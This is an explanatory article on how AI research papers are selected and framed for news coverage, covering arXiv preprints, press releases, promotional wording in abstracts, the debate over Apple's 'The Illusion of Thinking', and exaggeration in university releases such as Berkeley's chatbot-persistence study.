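# How AI research papers are chosen for the news, and what the choice does to public understanding

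## How an AI paper reaches the news

Only a small share of the papers that describe new artificial intelligence (AI) systems or test existing ones reach a newspaper, broadcaster or popular website. Several people handle a paper in turn, and each decides whether it goes further and how to describe it.

Researchers usually post a paper online first, and then a university press office, a company or a popular social media account promotes it. A reporter decides to write about it, and an editor adds a headline to the story. Other outlets and accounts repeat the story, often without going back to the paper. But some reporters find papers unaided, and a company may publish its announcement on the same day as the paper, or without a paper.

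### Posting the paper

Most AI papers first appear as preprints, which are papers that researchers post publicly before, or without, peer review. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Most AI preprints go to arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online server that holds more than three million papers in fields from physics to economics.

arXiv moderates papers but does not referee them. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject. They check that a submission belongs in its category, meets scholarly standards of form and would interest researchers in the field, and they can move it or turn it down. They give authors no feedback, and arXiv disclaims any approval of the methods or conclusions in the papers it hosts.

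arXiv's check is much quicker than peer review, which takes months. According to arXiv's timetable, *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives on a Monday morning normally goes public at 20:00 that evening, and one that arrives late on a Thursday afternoon goes public on Sunday evening.

Researchers decide more or less alone when to post a preprint, and they have several reasons to post early. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 academics who work in AI or human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Nine of them described preprinting as a norm of their community. Others wanted their work to be seen among a huge number of papers, had career goals in mind, or feared that a rival would publish the same idea first (a preprint is dated, so it shows who had the idea when). Some had also started posting earlier. One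 doctoral student used to wait until a conference had accepted the paper, but stopped waiting after ACL, a leading conference on language technology, dropped a rule that had barred authors from posting or tweeting about a paper in the two months before they submitted it. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each motive is, and two of the 15 academics had never posted a preprint.

Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later appear in a peer-reviewed venue. The estimate predates ChatGPT and the surge in papers that followed it, so the present figure may be different. On the day a preprint is posted, a reporter cannot tell whether it will pass review.

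### Promoting it

A new preprint has few readers outside its own field until somebody promotes it. The traditional tool is the press release, a news-style text that an institution writes to win coverage for its own work. At a university, press officers decide which papers get one. *An open letter to press officers who won't promote unembargoed research papers*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB), which publishes journals, discusses how they decide. An office cannot promote everything its scientists write, so it chooses partly by convenience, because reading a paper, interviewing its authors and checking the facts all take time. Coverage brings the university public attention, which helps it with applicants, donors and funders.

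Companies control more of this process themselves. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish research on their own websites, often with a plain-language post beside the technical paper, and announce it to very large followings on social media. The same company employs the researchers, hosts the paper, writes the announcement and, in many cases, sells the system the paper describes. It benefits commercially by attracting customers, investors and recruits, and by gaining some standing with governments.

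On social media, the person promoting a paper may have no connection with it. Some researchers and enthusiasts gain followers by posting a daily selection of papers from arXiv. Their posts also affect what researchers work on next. One doctoral student told Zhou and colleagues that hype on Twitter and in news articles made it tiring to keep up. The student said researchers could once spend a year on a good problem but now had to look for "low-hanging fruit".

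### Choosing it, headlining it, repeating it

Reporters and editors see far more material than they can use. Media scholars call the process of deciding what gets into the news gatekeeping, an idea that goes back to the social psychologist Kurt Lewin in 1943. Gatekeepers judge a story by its newsworthiness, which is how well it meets criteria such as relevance, impact, novelty and timeliness. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge drew up an influential list of criteria in 1965 from foreign news in Norwegian newspapers. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised it in 2001 and reexamined it in *What is News?* (2016) to see how far the criteria had changed. *News Values*, a set of teaching slides, defines surprise as something that "deviates from norm or shows stark contrasts" and magnitude as a potential effect on many people or a large effect on a few. None of these criteria concerns whether a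 finding is correct. Reporters treat accuracy as a duty that applies after they have chosen the story.

Which papers reach the news depends on reporters' time as well as on newsworthiness. A press release saves reporters work by supplying the finding in plain words, usually with a quotation and a telephone number. Scholars call this an information subsidy. A reporter on deadline gets a story that an editor will run, and sometimes the credit for having it first. Critics object that press releases lead journalists to pick stories for reasons other than their importance, and that the releases favour the organisations behind them.

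At many outlets, an editor rather than the reporter writes the headline. The editor wants people to click and read on, but many who see the headline will read nothing else.

After a large outlet covers a paper, the subject looks like a safe choice to reporters elsewhere, who watch what their competitors publish. Critics call this habit pack journalism. The second outlet gets a story with little work, but if its reporter relies on the first article and never reads the paper, the second article repeats any mistakes in the first.

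Researchers often measure this coverage with Altmetric, a company database that records mentions of papers in news outlets and on social media. Altmetric combines each paper's mentions into a single attention score, in which an article in the *Washington Post* adds more than a blog post, and a blog post adds more than a post on X. The company stresses that the score measures attention, not quality, and advises against comparing papers from different disciplines. Altmetric counts a news article only if it links to the paper or if the company's text-mining software, which works on English, matches the article to the paper. An article that credits "researchers at Stanford" without a link may therefore go uncounted.

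### Why AI differs from medicine

In medicine and much of biology, journals have traditionally stood between researchers and reporters. They control the timing of news through embargoes, which let reporters see a paper early if they agree not to publish until a set time. PLOS, a nonprofit publisher of scientific journals, has a typical *Embargo Policy*. It lets registered journalists read an article in advance but holds the news until 2 p.m. US Eastern time on the day of publication. EurekAlert! (2018), a service through which universities and journals send press releases to reporters, permits up to two weeks of advance access if the journal agrees, while the *Science* family of journals permits four days. When EurekAlert! surveyed its reporters in 2017, most thought five days was about right.

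An embargo gives reporters time to read the paper and call outside experts without fear that a competitor will publish first, and it lets the journal choose the day of coverage. By that day other scientists have reviewed the paper, and at PLOS anyone who reads the news can open the article too.

Once an AI preprint is on arXiv, anyone can read it, so an embargo would serve no purpose. A reporter who spends five days on the paper may publish days after other outlets. EurekAlert! typically accepts only embargoes set by the source of the research, usually a journal publisher or conference organiser. A company can still give reporters of its choice extra time by briefing them before it releases a model or a paper.

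Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where a committee of researchers does most of the reviewing, and the decision can come months after the preprint. By then any news story is old, and few outlets would run a second one to report that the paper had been accepted or rejected. Early publicity may also affect the decision. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but Zhou and colleagues cite a survey at two leading computer science conferences in which over a third of reviewers admitted to searching online for papers they were reviewing. A reviewer who looks up a paper that has made headlines will quickly learn who wrote it.

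The contrast with medicine has weakened somewhat. Biomedical researchers posted preprints in large numbers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some journals now put accepted papers online immediately, without an embargo, a practice ASBMB defends in its letter to press officers.

Companies also have more influence on AI news than on medical news. Drug companies fund and publish research too, but a journal usually has to accept their findings, and a regulator has to approve their products. An AI company can put a finding on its website the day it is ready. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Rasmus Nielsen wrote as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, summarises the evidence on coverage. In the institute's 2018 study of British media, nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements.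 Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, almost twice the share from academia. Those figures are old and cover all AI news, including product launches, so they cannot show how many stories about papers began with a company. They do suggest that reporters were used to taking AI news from companies well before ChatGPT appeared.

### How many papers there are

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, a record at that point, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a notice on arXiv's blog (Boboris, 2026). Submissions took about eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. Computer science, which includes most AI papers, has grown faster than arXiv as a whole. Gault (2026), a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, puts its growth at sixfold but does not make the period clear.

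arXiv's 40,363 papers in September come to about 1,345 a day. Reading each abstract for one minute would take more than 22 hours a day. The total includes astronomy, pure mathematics and many other subjects that an AI reporter doesn't have to cover, but no reporter could read even the AI papers, so any reporter who covers them has to depend on some kind of filter.

AI tools account for much of the recent growth because they make papers faster to write. Boboris says there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write before AI, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went far beyond it. That approach no longer works. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the press that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality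 papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. Gault also quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about salami papers, which are several articles cut from one study.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. It had already tightened its rules on review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and threatened a year's ban for careless AI-written work. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

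Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Most researchers also never write two papers in a month. October's total might have been even higher without the limit, but one month's total is not enough to tell.

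There are so many papers and so few reporters that a small advantage at any step could decide whether the public hears about a piece of research. A fashionable word in the title, a bold claim in a press release, a post from a popular account or the name of a famous university might win coverage for a paper that would otherwise have none. Headlines may change a finding, and reporters have to decide what to tell readers about papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The papers that make the news are not typical of the rest, and the stories stay online long after newer AI models have made the findings out of date, so readers may come to believe things about AI that research never showed or no longer shows.

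## Titles, abstracts and buzzwords

People who scan arXiv's daily lists mostly see a paper's title and its abstract, the summary at the top. Authors write both and have several ways to get them noticed.

Some authors coin a term that spreads beyond the paper. "Stochastic parrots", from the title of a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), gave critics a phrase they still use. "Cognitive debt", from a 2025 preprint about writing essays with ChatGPT, became a similar shorthand for worries about students. Anyone can repeat such a phrase without having read the paper. Other authors pick a dramatic title or give their method a catchy name in capitals. *LEAD: Breaking the No-Recovery Bottleneck in Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a paper on how language models carry out long tasks, has both a name and a coined phrase in its title. Names are also useful,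 because other researchers need something to call the method. Authors can also add adjectives such as "novel" and "groundbreaking", which often praise the work without adding information.

### Counting promotional words

Adjectives are the easiest of these devices to count. Most studies use a list that Neil Millar, Bojan Batalo and Brian Budgell published in 2022, based on the abstracts of 901,717 grant applications funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They included an adjective if it praised something and a writer could delete it, or swap in a neutral word, without changing the information in the sentence. The list's 139 words promote a project's importance ("critical"), novelty ("groundbreaking"), rigour ("robust"), scale ("comprehensive"), usefulness ("transformative") and a few other qualities. A program counts how many listed words a text contains per 100 words, so a 200-word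 abstract that contains "novel", "critical" and "robust" scores 1.5.

The method also counts words that aren't used to promote anything. For *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) took 50 sentences for each of the 11 novelty words, and three researchers judged from the context whether the word was promotional. They judged "groundbreaking" promotional every time and "innovative" 82% of the time, but "novel" only 36% of the time and "first" only 34% (a non-promotional use is "the first weeks of therapy"). The list includes "robust", "efficient" and "scalable", which can be technical terms in AI papers. A robust image classifier, for example, still works when somebody tampers with the picture. If more researchers study robustness, the score goes up even if nobody is boasting. The list also misses coined terms because it consists of adjectives.

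Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, applied this kind of count to roughly 2.8 million arXiv papers, 24.5 million biomedical papers from the PubMed database, and 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In NeurIPS abstracts, the rate of what they call "sensational language" rose from 1.10 words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two such words to about three in a 180-word abstract. Words about novelty reached 2.2 times their 2015 rate, and words about scale reached three times theirs.

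Rangarajan and Krishnan also split arXiv by subject to see whether all of science was changing in the same way. Promotional words became more common in the other arXiv subjects too, but more slowly, and the gap widened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They suspect that AI writing assistants add promotional words, though the timing alone cannot prove it. They wrote the paper to persuade NeurIPS to adopt writing standards, so they had a reason to stress the bad news, but anyone can repeat the count on the same public data. (Their own abstract scores zero.)

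Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found the same trend in a different sample. They searched 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024 for the 139 words and found an increase in all 23 fields. Business had the most promotional abstracts for most of the period, but computer science has overtaken it. Their sample leaves out much AI research, which appears at conferences rather than in journals, so the two studies complement each other fairly well.

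Cunningham and his co-authors also looked for signs of AI writing by scoring each abstract on its use of 300 words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "underscores". In the four sciences they compared, the quarter of abstracts with the most chatbot words had about 30% more promotional words than the quarter with the fewest. Some of that gap comes from the method, because "groundbreaking" counts as both a chatbot word and a promotional word.

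Acronyms have spread faster than adjectives. Rangarajan and Krishnan found 0.33 acronyms per 100 words in NeurIPS titles in 1987 and 3.21 in 2024. For ten-word titles, that is about one acronym in every 30 titles in 1987 and one in every three in 2024. Machine learning titles on arXiv reached 4.64 per 100 words in 2025, while titles in the other arXiv subjects stayed between about 2.1 and 2.8. The software counts any word made mostly of capitals as an acronym, so the figures include ordinary terms such as "LLM" (large language model) as well as catchy names.

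Biomedical abstracts still have more acronyms than NeurIPS abstracts, 4.30 per 100 words against 2.80, but doctors share much of that vocabulary, such as "CI" for confidence interval. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appear fewer than ten times in the whole NeurIPS collection, compared with 79% across science. The comparison is a little unfair because an acronym has far more chances to recur among millions of papers than among the 24,772 in the NeurIPS collection.

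### Whether the wording works

The best evidence that promotional language helps comes from grant proposals, because researchers can check which ones were funded. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the full text of 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 proposals from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). At the Danish foundation, each extra promotional word per 100 was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record, age and gender, the field, the year and the style of writing. The predicted chance of funding rose from 11% for the least promotional proposals to 21% for the most.

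That is a correlation, and good applicants may write with more confidence. The more promotional proposals did score higher on originality, measured by how unusual their combinations of references were. To look for a causal effect, Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms ("specific" for "unique") and had a language model score the tone before and after. When they replaced all of the words, the tone became less positive in about nine out of ten NIH and NSF proposals. The test is weak because they had trained the model to recognise positive wording and then removed that wording, and no human reviewer read the altered proposals. They also note that papers may work differently from grants, because a grant proposal has to promote something that does not exist yet.

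*Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares how strongly authors promoted their work in 15,328 *Nature Communications* articles with what the peer reviewers wrote about it. More promotion was associated with warmer reviews for highly original papers and with more disagreement among reviewers for moderately original ones. Because the journal had accepted all of these papers, the study cannot show whether promotion helps a paper get accepted.

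There is no clear evidence that flashy writing brings a paper more citations, which are references from later papers. Yang and Zhang list a 2008 study by Sagi and Yechiam in which papers with humorous titles received fewer citations. Rangarajan and Krishnan compared the most cited tenth of NeurIPS papers with the least cited tenth. The most cited had slightly easier abstracts, scoring 20.8 against 18.7 on a 100-point scale of reading ease, but both scores are very low.

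None of these studies measured news coverage, so they don't show how much a buzzword improves an AI paper's chance of being covered. Reporters are a different audience from grant reviewers, and may care more about a word like "illusion" than a word like "robust". Comparing papers that made the news with papers that did not would have the same problem as the grant study, because researchers with a surprising result also have more reason to choose a surprising title. A fair test would be to send reporters the same paper under one of two titles, assigned at random, and compare how many in each group followed it up.

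### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

A paper's title can differ greatly from the experiment it describes, as one famous case shows. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported tests of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. All six researchers worked at Apple, one of them as an intern. They used four puzzles instead of the usual mathematics tests, because the test questions might have been in the models' training data and nobody can make such tests harder in small steps.

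The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

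The Apple team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each against a counterpart that does not write out long working, and also OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and, in most cases, up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. A program checked the moves, and a single wrong move failed the attempt. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Accuracy fell to near zero for both on large puzzles, starting at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and only three pairs in River Crossing, which takes 11 moves. The reasoning models wrote less working as they neared the point of failure. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not improve their results.

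The title claimed more than the experiments showed. They measured accuracy on four puzzles, and the models' written working helped on the medium-sized ones. The researchers call the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" in their section on limitations. The long subtitle, about what reasoning models do well and badly as problems get more complex, is fair but dull. AI companies market the long working as "thinking", so a specialist might read the title as a criticism of a product label, while most other readers would take it as a judgement on whether AI can think.

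None of the 139 promotional words appears in the paper's title or in the abstract's most alarming phrase, "complete accuracy collapse", so counting them would have missed what made this paper stand out. The abstract on Apple's website ends by raising "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". A later version omits "crucial" and "true" but keeps the title.

Many readers took the strongest meaning. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* describes the first reactions on X, where one company founder announced that Apple had "just proved" that the models "don't actually reason at all". The technology site DIGIT reported that the models "don't truly reason", at least in their current form. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* described them as "getting stumped by simple children's games", although few children or adults could dictate 255 moves correctly without a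 set of pegs to look at.

Other outlets were more careful. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* explained that the results differed between easy, medium and hard puzzles, and mentioned that the study had come out days before Apple made AI announcements. 9to5Mac's *Apple's LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models* said the reactions made it sound as if the paper had "toppled the entire LLM industry", which was "far from true". *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* also covered the paper.

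Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought that the paper "got way more attention than it warranted" and that its title had drawn in people who already believed language models were overhyped. He may well be right, but Apple's name and the timing could also explain the attention, and one case is not enough to separate these effects.

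### The objections and the joke reply

The best-known reply began as a joke. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the American funder Open Philanthropy, had Anthropic's Claude Opus model write most of a short rebuttal and posted it on arXiv with "C. Opus" as the first author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) makes several objections, some much better than others.

The strongest objection concerns River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted the models' attempts at these sizes as failures. They later dropped them, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics" change there, and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs. The revised paper also stops the Tower of Hanoi at 12 disks. Lawsen had pointed out that each move takes about ten tokens, so the list of 8,191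 moves for 13 disks cannot fit into 64,000 tokens.

But the length limit does not explain the main result. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move in that puzzle around move 40 or 50. In his corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the failures come well below the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose; one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the unfinished answers, but not the early wrong moves.

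Lawsen includes a calculation that helps explain how a small, constant error rate can make accuracy drop so suddenly. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *T* steps in a row right with probability *p* to the power *T*. A model that makes 99% of its moves correctly will therefore solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never.

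Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this idea by running R1 without randomness in its choice of words. It failed at about the same sizes, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes. Better evidence for their view is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate does not obviously predict.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short computer program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that, like a mathematics teacher who bans calculators, they wanted to see the steps done by hand. The two sides disagree partly about what "reasoning" means. Lawsen thinks a model that can state the method has done the reasoning and only has to write out the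 steps, while the Apple team counts carrying out the steps reliably as part of reasoning.

The joke rebuttal spread almost as widely as the Apple paper it targeted. VentureBeat presented it as a new paper with an AI co-author. The telecoms trade publication RCR Wireless credited it to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back* and later had to run a correction. Lawsen had meant it as obvious satire. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him on learning from a researcher that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about this quality: "That's when I realised I'd messed up."

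The first version of the reply had errors, including a mix-up between five and ten tokens per move. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had welcomed the Apple paper, called the reply an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the River Crossing objection was correct. Some people shared the reply as a refutation of Apple and others later dismissed it as a hoax, but both accounts were incomplete.

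### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at a robotics centre in Madrid reran two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Apple's River Crossing result was therefore due in large part to a faulty test, while its Tower of Hanoi result held up. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports runs of up to eight disks in which no answer was cut off for length.

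Other researchers treated the failure as an engineering problem. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The system asked a language model for one small step at a time, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and repeated the question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Voting works because separate attempts seldom make the same mistake. The researchers leave open whether this counts as thinking. *LEAD* also studies how to keep a model on track through a long solution after giving it the winning strategy.

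*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) is the most recent test of the original claim. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. They call this "reasoning collapse" and place it at the puzzle size where accuracy falls fastest, but even a gently falling curve has such a point. They also assume that real reasoning would fail gradually and pattern matching suddenly, but their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies probabilities in the same way as Lawsen's, gives a sudden drop in either case.

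The narrow result has therefore held up better than the title. Language models that had to write out hundreds of exact moves in one go, without tools, were still making mistakes in spring 2026. Those mistakes are weak evidence of whether models can work out how to solve a problem, since much older models could already write a correct program for the same puzzle. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since that test, so the puzzle sizes at which models failed are probably out of date too.

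## Press releases and company announcements

Authors write titles and abstracts mainly for other researchers. An institution that wants a wider audience writes a second account for reporters, and far more people learn about the research from that account, or from news stories based on it, than from the paper.

### How a release is made

A university press release usually begins when a researcher tells the press office that a paper is coming out, or when a press officer notices one. The officer reads the paper, interviews one of the researchers and drafts a page or two with a headline, the main finding, a quotation and some background. The researchers check the draft. The office then puts the release on the university's website, emails it to reporters and often posts it on EurekAlert! or a similar service.

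*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) describes university releases as texts that scientists approve, so researchers have some control over the wording. The checking can be hurried, though. When another team asked nine British press offices to change their drafts shortly before release, press officers said it was normally impractical to get an author to approve a new quotation that late.

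Editors expect more stories from reporters than they used to, so the time a release saves matters more. A release is already written like a news story, in what journalists call the inverted pyramid, with the most important claim in the headline and first two sentences and the lesser details further down. A reporter can cut it from the bottom and publish the rest. Comparing it with the paper takes much longer. For *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), researchers needed three to four hours to compare each paper with its release and news stories.

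### How exaggeration reaches the news

Sumner's team investigated whether reporters or press offices were to blame for misleading health news. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the peer-reviewed paper behind each one, and 668 news stories about those papers. They checked the releases and stories for advice to readers that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect based only on a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or computer simulations.

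A release or story counted as exaggerated only if it claimed more than the paper did. If researchers found that people who drink more wine get more cancer, a story that linked wine with cancer would match the paper. A story that wine increases the risk of cancer would exaggerate it, because something else about wine drinkers could explain the pattern.

The releases exaggerated advice in 40% of cases, causal claims in 33% and relevance to people in 36%. News stories tended to exaggerate when the release did. Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019). The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated in each study.

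| Type of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | Odds ratio | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 6.5 | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 20 | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| People from animals or cells | 86% | 10% | 56 | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

Exaggeration was about four and a half times as common in the news after an exaggerated release (81%, against 18% after other releases), not 20 times as common. The figure of 20 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 81% gives odds of about 4.3 and 18% gives odds of about 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives about 20.

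The second study did not find the link for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that this is because of how exaggerated advice was defined. The method counts advice that isn't in the paper as exaggeration, even when a press officer has only added a warning not to eat too much chocolate. The results for causal claims and animal research were much more consistent between the two studies.

Neither study proves that releases cause the exaggeration. A scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may also oversell it in interviews with reporters, and everyone may be tempted to overstate some findings. But reporters read the releases, so a causal link is very plausible.

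Press officers have a reason to exaggerate if it wins coverage. The evidence that it does is surprisingly thin, though a small advantage is quite possible. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got at least one news story, against 50% of those without, a gap small enough to be chance. The gaps for advice and for animal research were also seven points and inconclusive. Bratton and colleagues again found no significant difference. But in both studies exaggerated releases did slightly better in every one of these comparisons, and Bratton and colleagues cite a study of 129 Dutch releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

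*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on press releases. Nine British press offices, at journals, universities and funders, sent in drafts before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of them to four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" or "might" for a correlation and a direct statement for an experiment. For the second, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got an irrelevant change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Two researchers who did not know which group a release belonged to then analysed the 2,257 news stories that followed.

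Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they had not. The difference is statistically significant but small. The suggestions had no clear effect on the stories' main claims.

Many press offices in the experiment had already become more careful, so the releases in the different groups were similar. The main claims were cautious or otherwise suitable in 91% of the releases with suggestions and 82% of those without. Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases by their final wording, regardless of their randomly assigned group. News headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32% when it did not. This larger gap has the same weakness as the earlier studies, because careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways.

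Cautious wording did not reduce coverage in the randomised comparison, where 55% of releases got into the news with or without it. But reporters often cut the caveats. Only 20% of stories explained whether the study could show cause and effect when the release did so, compared with almost none when it did not.

Press offices can evidently change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer such overstatements after the 2014 study appeared. All of this research concerns health, where researchers can compare a release with a peer-reviewed paper. AI releases often promote a preprint, which may already contain the exaggeration.

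### Ten minutes with a chatbot

A press release from the University of California, Berkeley, shows how hard it can be to tell where an exaggeration began. It promoted *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a preprint by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026). They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

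In the first experiment, participants had 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning for the last three. The control group worked without help throughout. Participants could skip any problem, wrong answers carried no penalty, and pay did not depend on the score. Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence.

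On the last three problems, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% and skipped 20%. The control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a chatbot user who could not do fractions could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 chatbot users, so the control group lost many of its weakest members before the comparison began.

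In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on easy fractions before introducing the chatbot. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, and removed it when they removed the chatbot. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, with chatbot users getting 71% right and the control group 77%. Chatbot users skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group 7%. That difference, about one extra skipped problem for every 11 people, could easily be chance.

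The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People who had used the chatbot got 76% of the questions right and skipped 8%, while the control group got 89% right and skipped 1%. These results are the best evidence for an effect on persistence, though they come from only 168 people after exclusions.

How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may already have been less keen on fractions, although the groups had done about equally well on the easy test at the start.

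Berkeley published its release on 9 October 2026. According to Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, the headline was "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things" and the text called the work a "landmark study".

To someone reading quickly, the headline describes lasting harm to a general ability. The researchers measured how many fraction or reading problems people skipped within minutes of losing a chatbot, when they had nothing to gain from trying. They say nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The headline also omits that the effect appeared after the chatbot was taken away. While people still had it, they solved more problems than the control group and gave up less often. The word "erodes" implies that people lost something they had, but the control group may instead have benefited from working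 through 11 or 12 more problems unaided.

### Who answers for the headline

The biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the release on the social network Bluesky two days later. He compared the study to an experiment in which people dig holes, some with shovels and some with trowels, and the experimenter takes the shovels away halfway through. Someone who loses a shovel may well give up sooner, but nobody would conclude that shovels damage the ability to dig. The comparison offers another explanation for the skipping, but it does not show that Liu and colleagues measured anything wrongly.

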